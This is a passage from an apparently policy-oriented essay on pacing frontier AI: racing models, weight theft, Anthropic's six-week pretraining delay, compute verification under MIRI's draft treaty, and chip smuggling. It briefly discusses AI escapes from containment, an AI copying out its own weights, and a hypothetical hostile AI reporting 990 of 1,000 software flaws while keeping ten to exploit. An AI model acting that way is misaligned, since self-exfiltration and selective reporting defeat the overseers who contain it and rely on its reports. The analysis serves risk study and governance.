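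The 2% is invented, and the result also depends on the failures being independent. Developers who use the same methods and suppliers may fail together. If in any year either all ten fail or none does, the risk over ten years is only 18%, the same as for one developer. A shared flaw therefore makes the total risk lower than it would be with independent failures, although it weakens layers of defence around a single AI. Dependence can also raise the total risk, when one company's speed makes the others less careful.

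Another assumption is that the yearly risk never changes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" because developers' choices determine the size of the risk. If each of the ten developers started at 2% and halved its risk every year, the chance of at least one failure over ten years would be about 33%, and it would hardly grow after that, however long they continued. Failure is eventually certain only if the risk falls too slowly. The risk might also rise, since each generation of AI is harder to contain than the last.

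The calculation also treats every failure as fatal, but people recovered from all the escapes of 2026. If only one failure in twenty were fatal, the risk of a fatal failure over ten years would be just under 10%, and developers could learn from the other nineteen. They don't always learn quickly, as OpenAI's second escape showed, and failures may become harder to survive as systems become more capable.

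### How racing changes the odds

Competition gives developers a reason to accept more risk than they would alone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of this in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and µ, with all values equally likely. Each team also chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

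Each team values its own working AI at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's working AI at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0, a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. The calculation is short when none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth s × e, where e is the enmity between teams. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and each of those wins is now more dangerous by ε. Gain and loss balance when s = µ/(en), or at complete safety if that exceeds 1. With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams settle on a 50% risk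 of disaster and five teams on 80%. Halving the enmity lowers the five-team risk to 60%.

Knowing more about the race makes it more dangerous. If e = 1 and µ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a special reason to gamble, which a team that doesn't know its own strength lacks. When everyone's strength is public, the strongest team wins, but it can take precautions only in proportion to its lead. When enmity (e) is 1, a team that is 0.3 ahead of the runner-up chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. At low enmity, making every team's strength public can be less dangerous than each team knowing only its own, but it is never more dangerous for teams to know nobody's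 strength, including their own.

More teams nearly always mean more danger. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than shortcuts. In that case, only weak teams take shortcuts, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

Armstrong and colleagues don't consider a team that publicly commits itself to complete safety (s = 1), but their assumptions imply what would happen. If two teams would otherwise settle on a 50% risk of disaster, and one makes this commitment and the other believes it, the other can take fewer shortcuts and still be the likely winner. Its best safety level rises from 0.5 to about 0.82, and the risk falls to about 12%. With five teams, the remaining four still have to beat one another, so the risk falls only from 80% to about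 75%. One developer's restraint therefore helps most when it has very few rivals and they can see that the restraint is real.

The model is too simple to predict what real companies will do, because its teams choose their safety level only once and every shortcut brings a proportional gain in speed. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected shortcuts to add very little speed, because he thought making an AI friendly would take at most a tenth as much work as building the rest of it. He expected that to change once computing power became plentiful enough.

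### How capability spreads

A developer can also create new rivals by accident. A trained model consists of its weights, so anyone who steals a copy of them can run the model without the developer's enclosure, monitors or staff. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Thieves would need enough hardware to run the model, but not the far larger data centre that trained it. They could also retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests.

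A developer can also slow theft by limiting how fast any data can leave its data centre. At one megabyte per second, copying a terabyte of weights would take more than 11 days. The same limit would hinder an AI trying to copy itself out. But a company with millions of customers has to send out data much faster than that, so it would need to keep some copies of the weights behind faster connections.

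Rivals can also benefit from a stronger model without stealing it, by training their own model on its answers, which researchers call distillation. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because the Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil from and less worth stealing.

Some developers publish their models' weights. The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the leading American systems. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, and anyone who downloads it can alter it. If the gap stays this size, a capability that a leading developer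 contains today will be available within about a year to anyone with suitable hardware, a group that grows as costs fall. Companies may stop publishing weights when their models become dangerous enough, but the capability would still spread if even one company with such a model kept publishing.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In June 2026 Anthropic argued that a pause would make sense only if it were widely respected. "Whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead," it wrote, according to Olson and Schechner in the *Wall Street Journal*. A day earlier, OpenAI had said that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must set the rules. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* (2026) reports both positions. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down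 unilaterally.

In November Anthropic, acting alone, delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would use it mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. The company also moved more than 100 technical staff from developing and running its most advanced models to safety-related work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It continued to sell its existing models.

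In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect, but the effect is still small because other research continues during the six weeks, so Anthropic loses only a small part of its progress.

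Lifland expects more from a second measure. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. He estimates that if this continued throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same group's forecasting model and find that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

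In September, Amodei (2026) had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it to advance alignment. Neither measure comes close to providing that much time. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85.

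Yet six weeks is a large loss for a company whose American rivals are rarely more than a few months away. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up nearly half its lead. A company that gives up that much for two or three days has little reason to do it again unless others join in, which supports the third claim.

Counting days leaves out part of the benefit. Better security for the weights protects everyone from a thief who would run the model carelessly, and better alignment makes the next model less dangerous if it gets out. Amodei also hopes that rivals will copy good practices, partly because job candidates who choose Anthropic tell the companies they turn down why. His evidence is mostly his own experience. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that OpenAI also wants to pace development, though wanting to is easier than delaying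 a model. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa gave a slowdown "zero chance", saying Elon Musk would never agree to one. Anthropic announced its delay only on 30 November, so it is too early to know whether anyone will follow.

### Using a contained AI for defence

A developer with a lead could use its contained AI to find and fix weaknesses before anyone less careful had an equally strong AI. Amodei expects well-directed AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. This is a good reply to the card-deck argument, because such an AI would help stop dangerous systems elsewhere.

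For this to work, the lead has to be longer than the time needed to put the defences in place. Suppose careless rivals are six months behind. If the AI needs one month to find the flaws in some important software, vendors need three to write and test the repairs, and users need another three to install them, the protection arrives a month late. AI can speed up the search and much of the repair work, but it can't make every hospital install an update. Most of the flaws Anthropic has identified in open-source projects still have no confirmed patch. Replacing vulnerable equipment in a power grid could take years. Any time the developer spends strengthening its own containment leaves less of the six-month lead for putting these defences in place.

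The developer also has to keep its lead, because defences that stop an AI as capable as the one it has contained may fail against next year's more capable models. That gives even a careful company a reason to build more powerful systems quickly.

How much the developer must trust its AI depends on the task. If the AI reports a software flaw and demonstrates it, experts can confirm the flaw and inspect the repair without trusting the AI. But suppose a hostile AI finds 1,000 flaws and reports 990. Repairing those makes the software safer against other attackers, while the AI, or a stolen copy of it, could still exploit the other ten. A second AI might find some of them, but nobody could be sure it had found them all.

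A developer would need to trust its AI far more to let it run defences directly, for instance by watching networks and responding to attacks within seconds. The AI would need wide access to the systems it was protecting, and people would have no time to check each decision. The developer would then be relying more on the AI's alignment than on its containment.

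## How would surveillance and restriction work?

A global restriction would bind rivals that a careful developer cannot control. To enforce it, governments would have to find out who was building a powerful AI and stop them. How hard that would be depends mostly on what it takes to build one.

In his 2000 essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, Bill Joy contrasted nuclear weapons, which need rare materials and large plants, with genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, where knowledge alone might be enough to cause a disaster. He therefore proposed that people relinquish the most dangerous technologies and stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. He expected verification to resemble the checks on biological weapons, on a far larger scale, but he didn't set size limits or design inspections. He also wanted scientists to adopt an ethical code like the Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues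 who broke it.

*Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2014), a survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, considered international mass surveillance as one way to catch people building AGI in secret. They found it ethically troubling and politically unlikely, and noted that advanced research usually needs large investments, which less intrusive monitoring might detect. They also reported the writer Gwern Branwen's argument that governments could easily regulate the few very expensive factories that make computer chips. Most recent proposals start from the fact that frontier AI now needs thousands of specialised chips.

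### What inspectors could watch

Advanced chips are the easiest part of AI development to watch. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print their finest patterns, and three companies make the high-speed memory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and concludes that inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a data centre. Nobody could currently build a secret factory for the most advanced chips, so a cheater would have to divert finished chips and falsify the records.

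The chips already in use are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but around a million would remain untraced.

Power use and cooling equipment make large data centres detectable. Researchers measure a data centre's size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and has cooling equipment that looks unusual on a building of 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 has cooling equipment like a hospital's or hotel's, and a site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and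 missed all four below that level. This was one small test, and intelligence agencies may do better.

These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a government could put 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, though only under demanding conditions. Such a site would be easiest to detect during construction, because few factories make suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables broadcast their positions. A data centre in a mine would be easier to build unnoticed, since the digging could pass for ordinary mining.

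A training run has no outward sign of its own. Someone breaking the restriction would have to hide the building if they used a secret data centre, or make the run look like permitted work if they used a declared one.

Model weights are much harder to watch than chips because they are easy to copy, so governments would have to rely mainly on preventing theft. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) doubts that companies' security would withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. But a thief would still have to hide the chips used to run the stolen model.

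Published research is easy to monitor, while secret research may leave almost no trace. Scher cites a finding that about half the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power to develop than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no way to find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so anyone trying to overtake the leading models would need more chips and be easier to detect.

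Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, which is few enough that inspectors could interview them and keep track of where they work. A cheater would have to explain why some of them had gone quiet. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected an American bomb project partly because papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing.

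### MIRI's draft treaty

The most complete plan is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2010, under its old name, MIRI had warned that such a treaty would be hard to enforce.

The United States and China would sign first and other countries would join later. The two would form an Executive Council that acts only when both agree. Under it, a technical body would register chips, review training runs and coordinate inspections.

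The draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. Anyone may train a model with fewer than 10^22 operations. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must give inspectors access to the code and data, use only approved methods, and get written permission from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. Above 10^24, training is illegal, with exemptions for uses such as medicine. For models that already exist, the ban on further training starts at 10^23. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations, which is above the highest threshold. MIRI set the limits low to leave a margin in case better methods made smaller training runs more dangerous.

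Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the cluster at a well-funded university lab. Countries would have 120 days to register these clusters and would update the register at least every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models, but would need approval to move the chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified that it had been destroyed.

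MIRI chose 16 because a cluster of that size would need about two years to reach the banned level. Larger clusters would get there much sooner, so inspectors would look for them first:

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 operations | Time to 10^24 operations | Target for finding all such clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
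| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

For clusters of 1,000 or fewer, the target roughly matches the time a cluster would need to break the ban. The two-year target for the smallest clusters, given in an appendix, is more realistic than the 120 days in the treaty itself. A cluster of 1,000 that inspectors missed could complete an illegal training run in 12 days. That would be a serious violation but would not produce a superintelligence, since many existing models took more than 10^24 operations to train.

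The draft also restricts research, because better methods would let people build the same AI with fewer chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. They would restrict work on more powerful or more efficient ways to train general AI, on training across scattered sites, and on better AI chips and ways to make them. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. Each country would set its own penalties for illegal research, and American and Chinese auditors might work inside the riskiest organisations.

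A country accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could then order a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and no country would face more than 20 visits a year. If the Council confirmed a violation, it could require closer monitoring, order the country to give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the draft authorises cyberattacks and military strikes on the facilities, even in countries that never signed. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment.

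Challenge inspections need the Council's unanimous approval, so the United States and China could each veto a visit to its own sites. Inspections would therefore be least dependable in the two countries best able to build a superintelligence. A veto would look suspicious, though, and each country would still have its own spies and satellites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, the accused country has no right to refuse a challenge inspection, although Scher notes that no member has yet used the procedure.

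### Which checks exist today

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six methods of verification, each of which could eventually catch large violations by itself. Three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies), and governments could start using them with little preparation. The other three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. Baker and colleagues think cheaters could probably get around these three until researchers make substantial progress.

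A big secret project needs builders, engineers and suppliers, and any of them might talk. Scher suggests copying a US financial regulator that gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. MIRI's draft would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Nobody knows how well these measures would work against a government that chose its staff for loyalty and watched them closely.

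Record-keeping and on-site inspection don't need new technology either. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that firms record each time they transfer or store chip components, and that inspectors audit the factories' stock. The US nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The international nuclear agency monitors sites around the world with more than 1,400 cameras.

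It is harder to tell what a declared chip is doing. Inspectors would mainly want to distinguish training a model from running a finished one, which is called inference. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power draw of one Nvidia H200 chip ten million times a second. They could separate training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy using five-second recordings, even with models they had not used to develop the method. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tries to do the same with counters already built into the chips, and its tests include 59 disguised training jobs. Built-in counters are cheaper than a probe on every chip, but a government that controlled the machines might falsify the readings.

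A power meter for a whole site reveals much less. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), all five non-training loads tested looked like training, including ordinary inference with requests arriving in a regular rhythm. In one real form of training, the chips don't work in step, and two of the three detection methods recognised it only about half the time. Site readings can therefore help inspectors decide where to look, but they are poor proof of a violation. A cheater could also hide among compliant sites if many of them set off alarms.

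Inspectors could instead limit what the chips can do. With 2025 methods, training a large model needed much faster connections between chips than running one did, so a site with slow cables could run existing models but not train large new ones. This would stop working if someone found a good way to train over slow connections, which is one reason MIRI wants to restrict research on such methods.

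MIRI's draft cites an estimate that developers need two to five years to build chips that can report their own use and resist tampering by a competent state. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site, and operators would have to switch off any chips whose activity the inspectors couldn't verify. A strict regime could therefore start before the technology is ready, but it would greatly burden people who use AI. In an open letter signed in July and quoted in tomsmilton's *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, AI company employees asked the US government to support work on such tools.

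AI may also weaken the checks that governments could use today. Scher expects that by the time an agreement takes effect, AI will probably be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it. A secret project would then need chips and a copy of a capable model but few human experts, so inspectors would have fewer people to interview and there would be fewer potential whistleblowers. Inspectors would also have to check what people use existing models for, which is harder than detecting training.

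### Aguirre's higher limits

The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes looser limits in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*. He would cap the total computation behind any AI's output at 10^27 operations, a thousand times MIRI's limit on training. He would also cap an AI's running speed at 10^20 operations per second, very roughly what 100,000 H100s can do.

Aguirre would build much of the enforcement into the chips. Each chip would connect only to others on an approved list and stop working when its licence ran out. A regulator could check a chip's location by timing its reply to a signed message, because no signal travels faster than light. If the reply came back within two milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 kilometres. Aguirre thinks current chips already have the features needed for a first version. In its draft, MIRI is more sceptical that these features would withstand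 a government determined to break them.

The higher cap would be easier to police. At the speeds in MIRI's table, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would need about three years to reach 10^27 operations, so anyone trying to break the cap faster would need a much larger and more conspicuous site. But the cap would permit far more powerful models, since no AI had used that much computation when Aguirre proposed it. He concedes that a compute cap is unlikely to prevent dangerous AGI unless it is quite low. He would therefore add licensing and make developers strictly liable for harm from any AI that is highly capable, general and autonomous.

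### What an ideal version could achieve

If every country joined a treaty like MIRI's, inspectors found every large cluster and the monitoring worked, nobody could train an AI much more powerful than existing ones. People could keep using the AI they already had, as long as it was not dangerous, and developers could work on alignment without fear that a careless rival would overtake them. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last as long as that work takes, potentially decades. They believed in 2025 that their treaty would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if countries adopted it immediately, but they said the political will did not exist.

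Some secret work might continue. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100 chips could perform about 3 × 10^25 operations in a year, in the same range as the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. As far as anyone knows, that would be far too little to build a superintelligence with current methods.

The treaty would also have to take effect before anyone trained a catastrophically dangerous model. Once the weights of such a model had spread, governments would have to control every computer able to run it.

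## What would wear a global restriction down?

A treaty that worked at first would have to keep working until people knew how to build a safe superintelligence, which might take decades. The fourth of the five claims is that no restriction would last that long.

In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A small group with enough skill and money can carry out a local strategy, such as a research project. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large group, such as a country's voters, and can take decades of campaigning. A unanimous strategy needs everybody, because a single defector can defeat it. He wrote that speeding up a good technology takes a local strategy, slowing down a dangerous one is difficult and takes a majoritarian strategy, and halting a technology "tends to require an impossible unanimous strategy".

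That goes further than the 2010 paper's remark that a treaty would be hard to enforce, and it is too strong for AI in 2026. A country can refuse to join a ban and still be unable to break it. A few governments have power over the companies that make the chips frontier AI needs, and if those governments agreed, they could deny the chips to everyone else. Yudkowsky himself has come to favour a halt, and in 2023 called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs.

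But his objection would grow stronger if AI became easier to build. The 2008 chapter includes a joke, Moore's Law of Mad Science, that the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. A restriction that begins with a few governments controlling a few factories could eventually need the cooperation of everyone who owns a good computer.

### Falling requirements

Suppose that training an AI with some dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations, and that a treaty bans training runs above 10^24. Developers who comply can use only a hundredth of the operations they need. If better methods cut the requirement threefold every year, it drops to about 1.2 × 10^24 after four years, and a few months later a developer can reach the capability legally. With this 100-fold gap, if the requirement falls r-fold a year, the limit lasts log(100) ÷ log(r) years. If a ban on research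 slowed the fall to 1.3-fold a year, the limit would last about eighteen years.

| Yearly fall in the requirement | Limit of 10^24 lasts | Limit of 10^22 lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 17.6 years | 35 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 13-fold | 1.8 years | 3.6 years |

With a threefold yearly fall, making the limit a hundred times stricter adds only about four years. Slowing the fall to 1.3-fold adds thirteen.

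The 13-fold rate is Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate of how fast the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling. On one test of PhD-level science, a score of 75% cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. But these figures measure the cost of using a finished model rather than the computation needed to train one. Prices also fall when chips get cheaper or sellers accept lower profits. Developers often distil a small, cheap model from a large, expensive one, which may take little computation but is impossible without the large model. A treaty that stopped new large models would leave developers with nothing better than existing models to distil from, so training requirements would probably fall more slowly than prices have.

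Secret projects would benefit from better methods before legal projects did. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100 chips would need just over three years to perform 10^26 operations. If methods became three times as efficient each year, after two years the cluster could get the same result in about four months, which would give inspectors much less time to find it.

Governments could lower the limits as methods improved, but the limits would soon be too low to reduce much further. MIRI's draft treaty already covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. If the computing power needed to train a given system fell threefold each year, the limit would have to drop to one H100 within about two and a half years, and inspectors would then be looking for single chips.

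Much therefore depends on whether a restriction on research would work. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down, prompted a long argument about this. One commenter on the announcement thought researchers would probably discover and publish a method efficient enough to make an AI superhuman on modest hardware, and wanted governments to restrict what AI researchers may publish and teach, as the US government has done with military radar since the Second World War. Another commenter estimated that about 90% of progress in methods depends on having a lot of computing power, so restricting chips would slow research too. A contributor to the scenario guessed that heavy restrictions on chips might buy 15 to 30 years on their own. With a hundredfold margin, that would mean computing requirements fall only about 1.2- to 1.4-fold a year.

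All of these are guesses. One of the scenario's authors replied that secrecy, by limiting what researchers can say, would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is. Another participant pointed out that if the United States and China inspected each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of any very efficient method, and each could use it without the other knowing.

### What a cheater stands to gain

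A government that could break the restriction would weigh the gain against the risk. Suppose successful cheating brings it 10 units of benefit, and getting caught does it 50 units of harm through sanctions, lost trade and lost trust. If p is the chance of getting caught, the expected value of cheating is 10(1 − p) − 50p, or 10 − 60p. That is negative once p exceeds one in six, so inspectors who would miss most violations could still deter them.

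Slow projects are also more likely to get caught. If inspectors have a 2% chance of finding a secret project in any month, their chance of finding it is about 18% over ten months and about half over three years. That risk gives a government good reason not to start a project that would take years, but it is small for one that would take only weeks. Better training methods shorten projects, so they weaken deterrence as well as the limit itself.

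Leaders might believe that the first superintelligence would put its owner permanently ahead of everyone else. If they value that lead at 1,000 instead of 10, restraint is the better choice only when the chance of getting caught exceeds 95%. Even that may be too optimistic, because nobody could punish a government that had already gained that lead. Other countries would have to discover the project and stop it before it finished, perhaps by sabotage.

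Fear can tempt a government to cheat as much as ambition does. If a government would lose 1,000 from a rival's victory and 50 from the penalty for cheating, then even a 10% suspicion that the rival is cheating amounts to an expected loss of 100, twice the penalty. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, therefore argues that restraint is rational only for a country that is confident the other is restrained too. Wagman, who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, accepts that nobody can verify compliance perfectly. She wants cheating to be detectable and penalized heavily enough that a country would gain nothing by it. She also proposes something less than a permanent limit, in which governments would agree beforehand on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in how much AI research AI does by itself, and would slow particular kinds of work when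 the signs appeared.

However, superintelligence is a prize only for a government that expects to control it. Suppose leaders think there is an even chance that a superintelligence they built in secret would turn on them, and they count that as a loss of 1,000. Their average gain from building one is then zero, and almost any penalty would deter them. Persuading governments that the danger is real could therefore do as much for a treaty as better inspections. Progress on alignment would strain a treaty, because cheating would become more attractive as superintelligence seemed safer. The treaty's survival would also depend on the most optimistic government able to cheat, and that government may well be wrong about the risk.

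### Leaks in the American chip controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. This is much narrower than a global restriction on AI, but it is the nearest thing to a test of how well governments can keep chips from people who want them.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 was equivalent to 660,000 H100s, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate is about a third of all the computing power in China. It is also more than China bought legally from foreign companies, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts at about 460,000 H100-equivalents. The smuggled chips are spread among many buyers, but if one project could run them all together, it would reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations in about 25 minutes.

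The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Indictments and press investigations account for almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, though courts have yet to test most of the allegations. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of the smuggling has been detected, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. By the calculation above, a one-in-four chance of getting caught should deter anyone who faces a penalty more than three times the gain. Smugglers carried on, so the penalties must seem smaller than that to them, or fall on someone else. Selling the restricted chips is not illegal inside China.

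Some of the alleged smuggling schemes were conspicuous. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes a firm in Bangkok that reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Running them would have taken over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia couldn't find about 50,000 of them in a late-2025 audit. Nvidia later said that it had located substantially all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Even if Nvidia is right, the case shows that a manufacturer can take a long time to locate its own chips.

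Reports of restricted chips in China continued through the autumn of 2026. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace the chips' likely routes into the country, including purchases by universities and shipments through third countries. A Reuters review found more than $3 billion worth of Chinese computing projects built around restricted Nvidia processors, according to AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026). Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found traces of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models. *Banned Nvidia Blackwell AI racks surface in China* (Haslam, 2026) reports racks of the same chips in a Chinese data centre.

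Chinese companies also used restricted chips by renting time on them in other countries. This was generally legal as long as neither the owner of the chips nor its parent company was headquartered in China. King (2026) calculated in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could already be adding more than 60% to China's AI computing power. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of the total.

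Since 19 November 2026, the United States has restricted renting by requiring exporters to get a licence for advanced chips going to data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Closing this obvious gap in the original controls took four years, and it is too early to tell how well the new rule works.

The controls still have some value despite the leaks. Epoch's middle estimate is that smuggled chips made up about 3% of the world's AI computing power, which implies that all the chips in China made up only about 9%. Under a treaty, China's government would also have promised to help find chips, whereas it has no reason to help the United States keep them out of China now. If it broke that promise, though, inspectors would be up against a state, which can hide chips far better than a trading company can.

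### A deal worked out in detail

AI Futures Project tried to work out, year by year, what would happen to such a treaty. In its scenario, which it offers as a recommendation and not a forecast, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Companies in many countries still improve their AI, but slowly, and they publish their research so that each government can see what the others are doing.

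The authors expect governments to find nearly all the chips, including 98.5% of those that already exist, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with one of the authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, report that a secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the open ones. In the scenario, the secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at that point and uses roughly half of them for AI research, so the open projects have about 200 times as much computing power as the secret one.

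That assumption may be too favourable. If 1.5% of 200 million H100-equivalents went missing, that would be three million, six times what the secret project has, although one project would be unlikely to get them all. Smugglers may also have brought more chips into China by 2025 than the scenario allows for, though many of those will be obsolete by 2029.

The result also depends on the open projects continuing to advance. In *AI 2040*, a secret project has to catch up with rivals that improve every year. Under a complete halt like MIRI's, the legal frontier would stand still, and even a slow secret project would eventually pass it. But the secret project in *AI 2040* would also get new methods from open research, while MIRI would restrict the research that produces them.

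A deal can also fail without anyone cheating, because governments change their minds. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the scenario's writers see about a 48% chance that their deal would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 6% a year, or 73% over twenty years. The writers' individual estimates of the chance that the plan happens at all are only 3–15%. Friedman objects that they show in detail how governments could count chips but assume the political change that would make governments want to.

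Public opinion in the United States is favourable for now. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. But the poll did not measure what people would give up to slow it down. A treaty that worked would also end the alarming news that had built support for it, while people would still notice the medicines and profits they were missing.

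### How earlier bans have fared

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons never took effect. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or control every dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mines to processing plants. No country could veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was in place. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and refused to give up its veto. It was already working on its own bomb, which it tested in August 1949.

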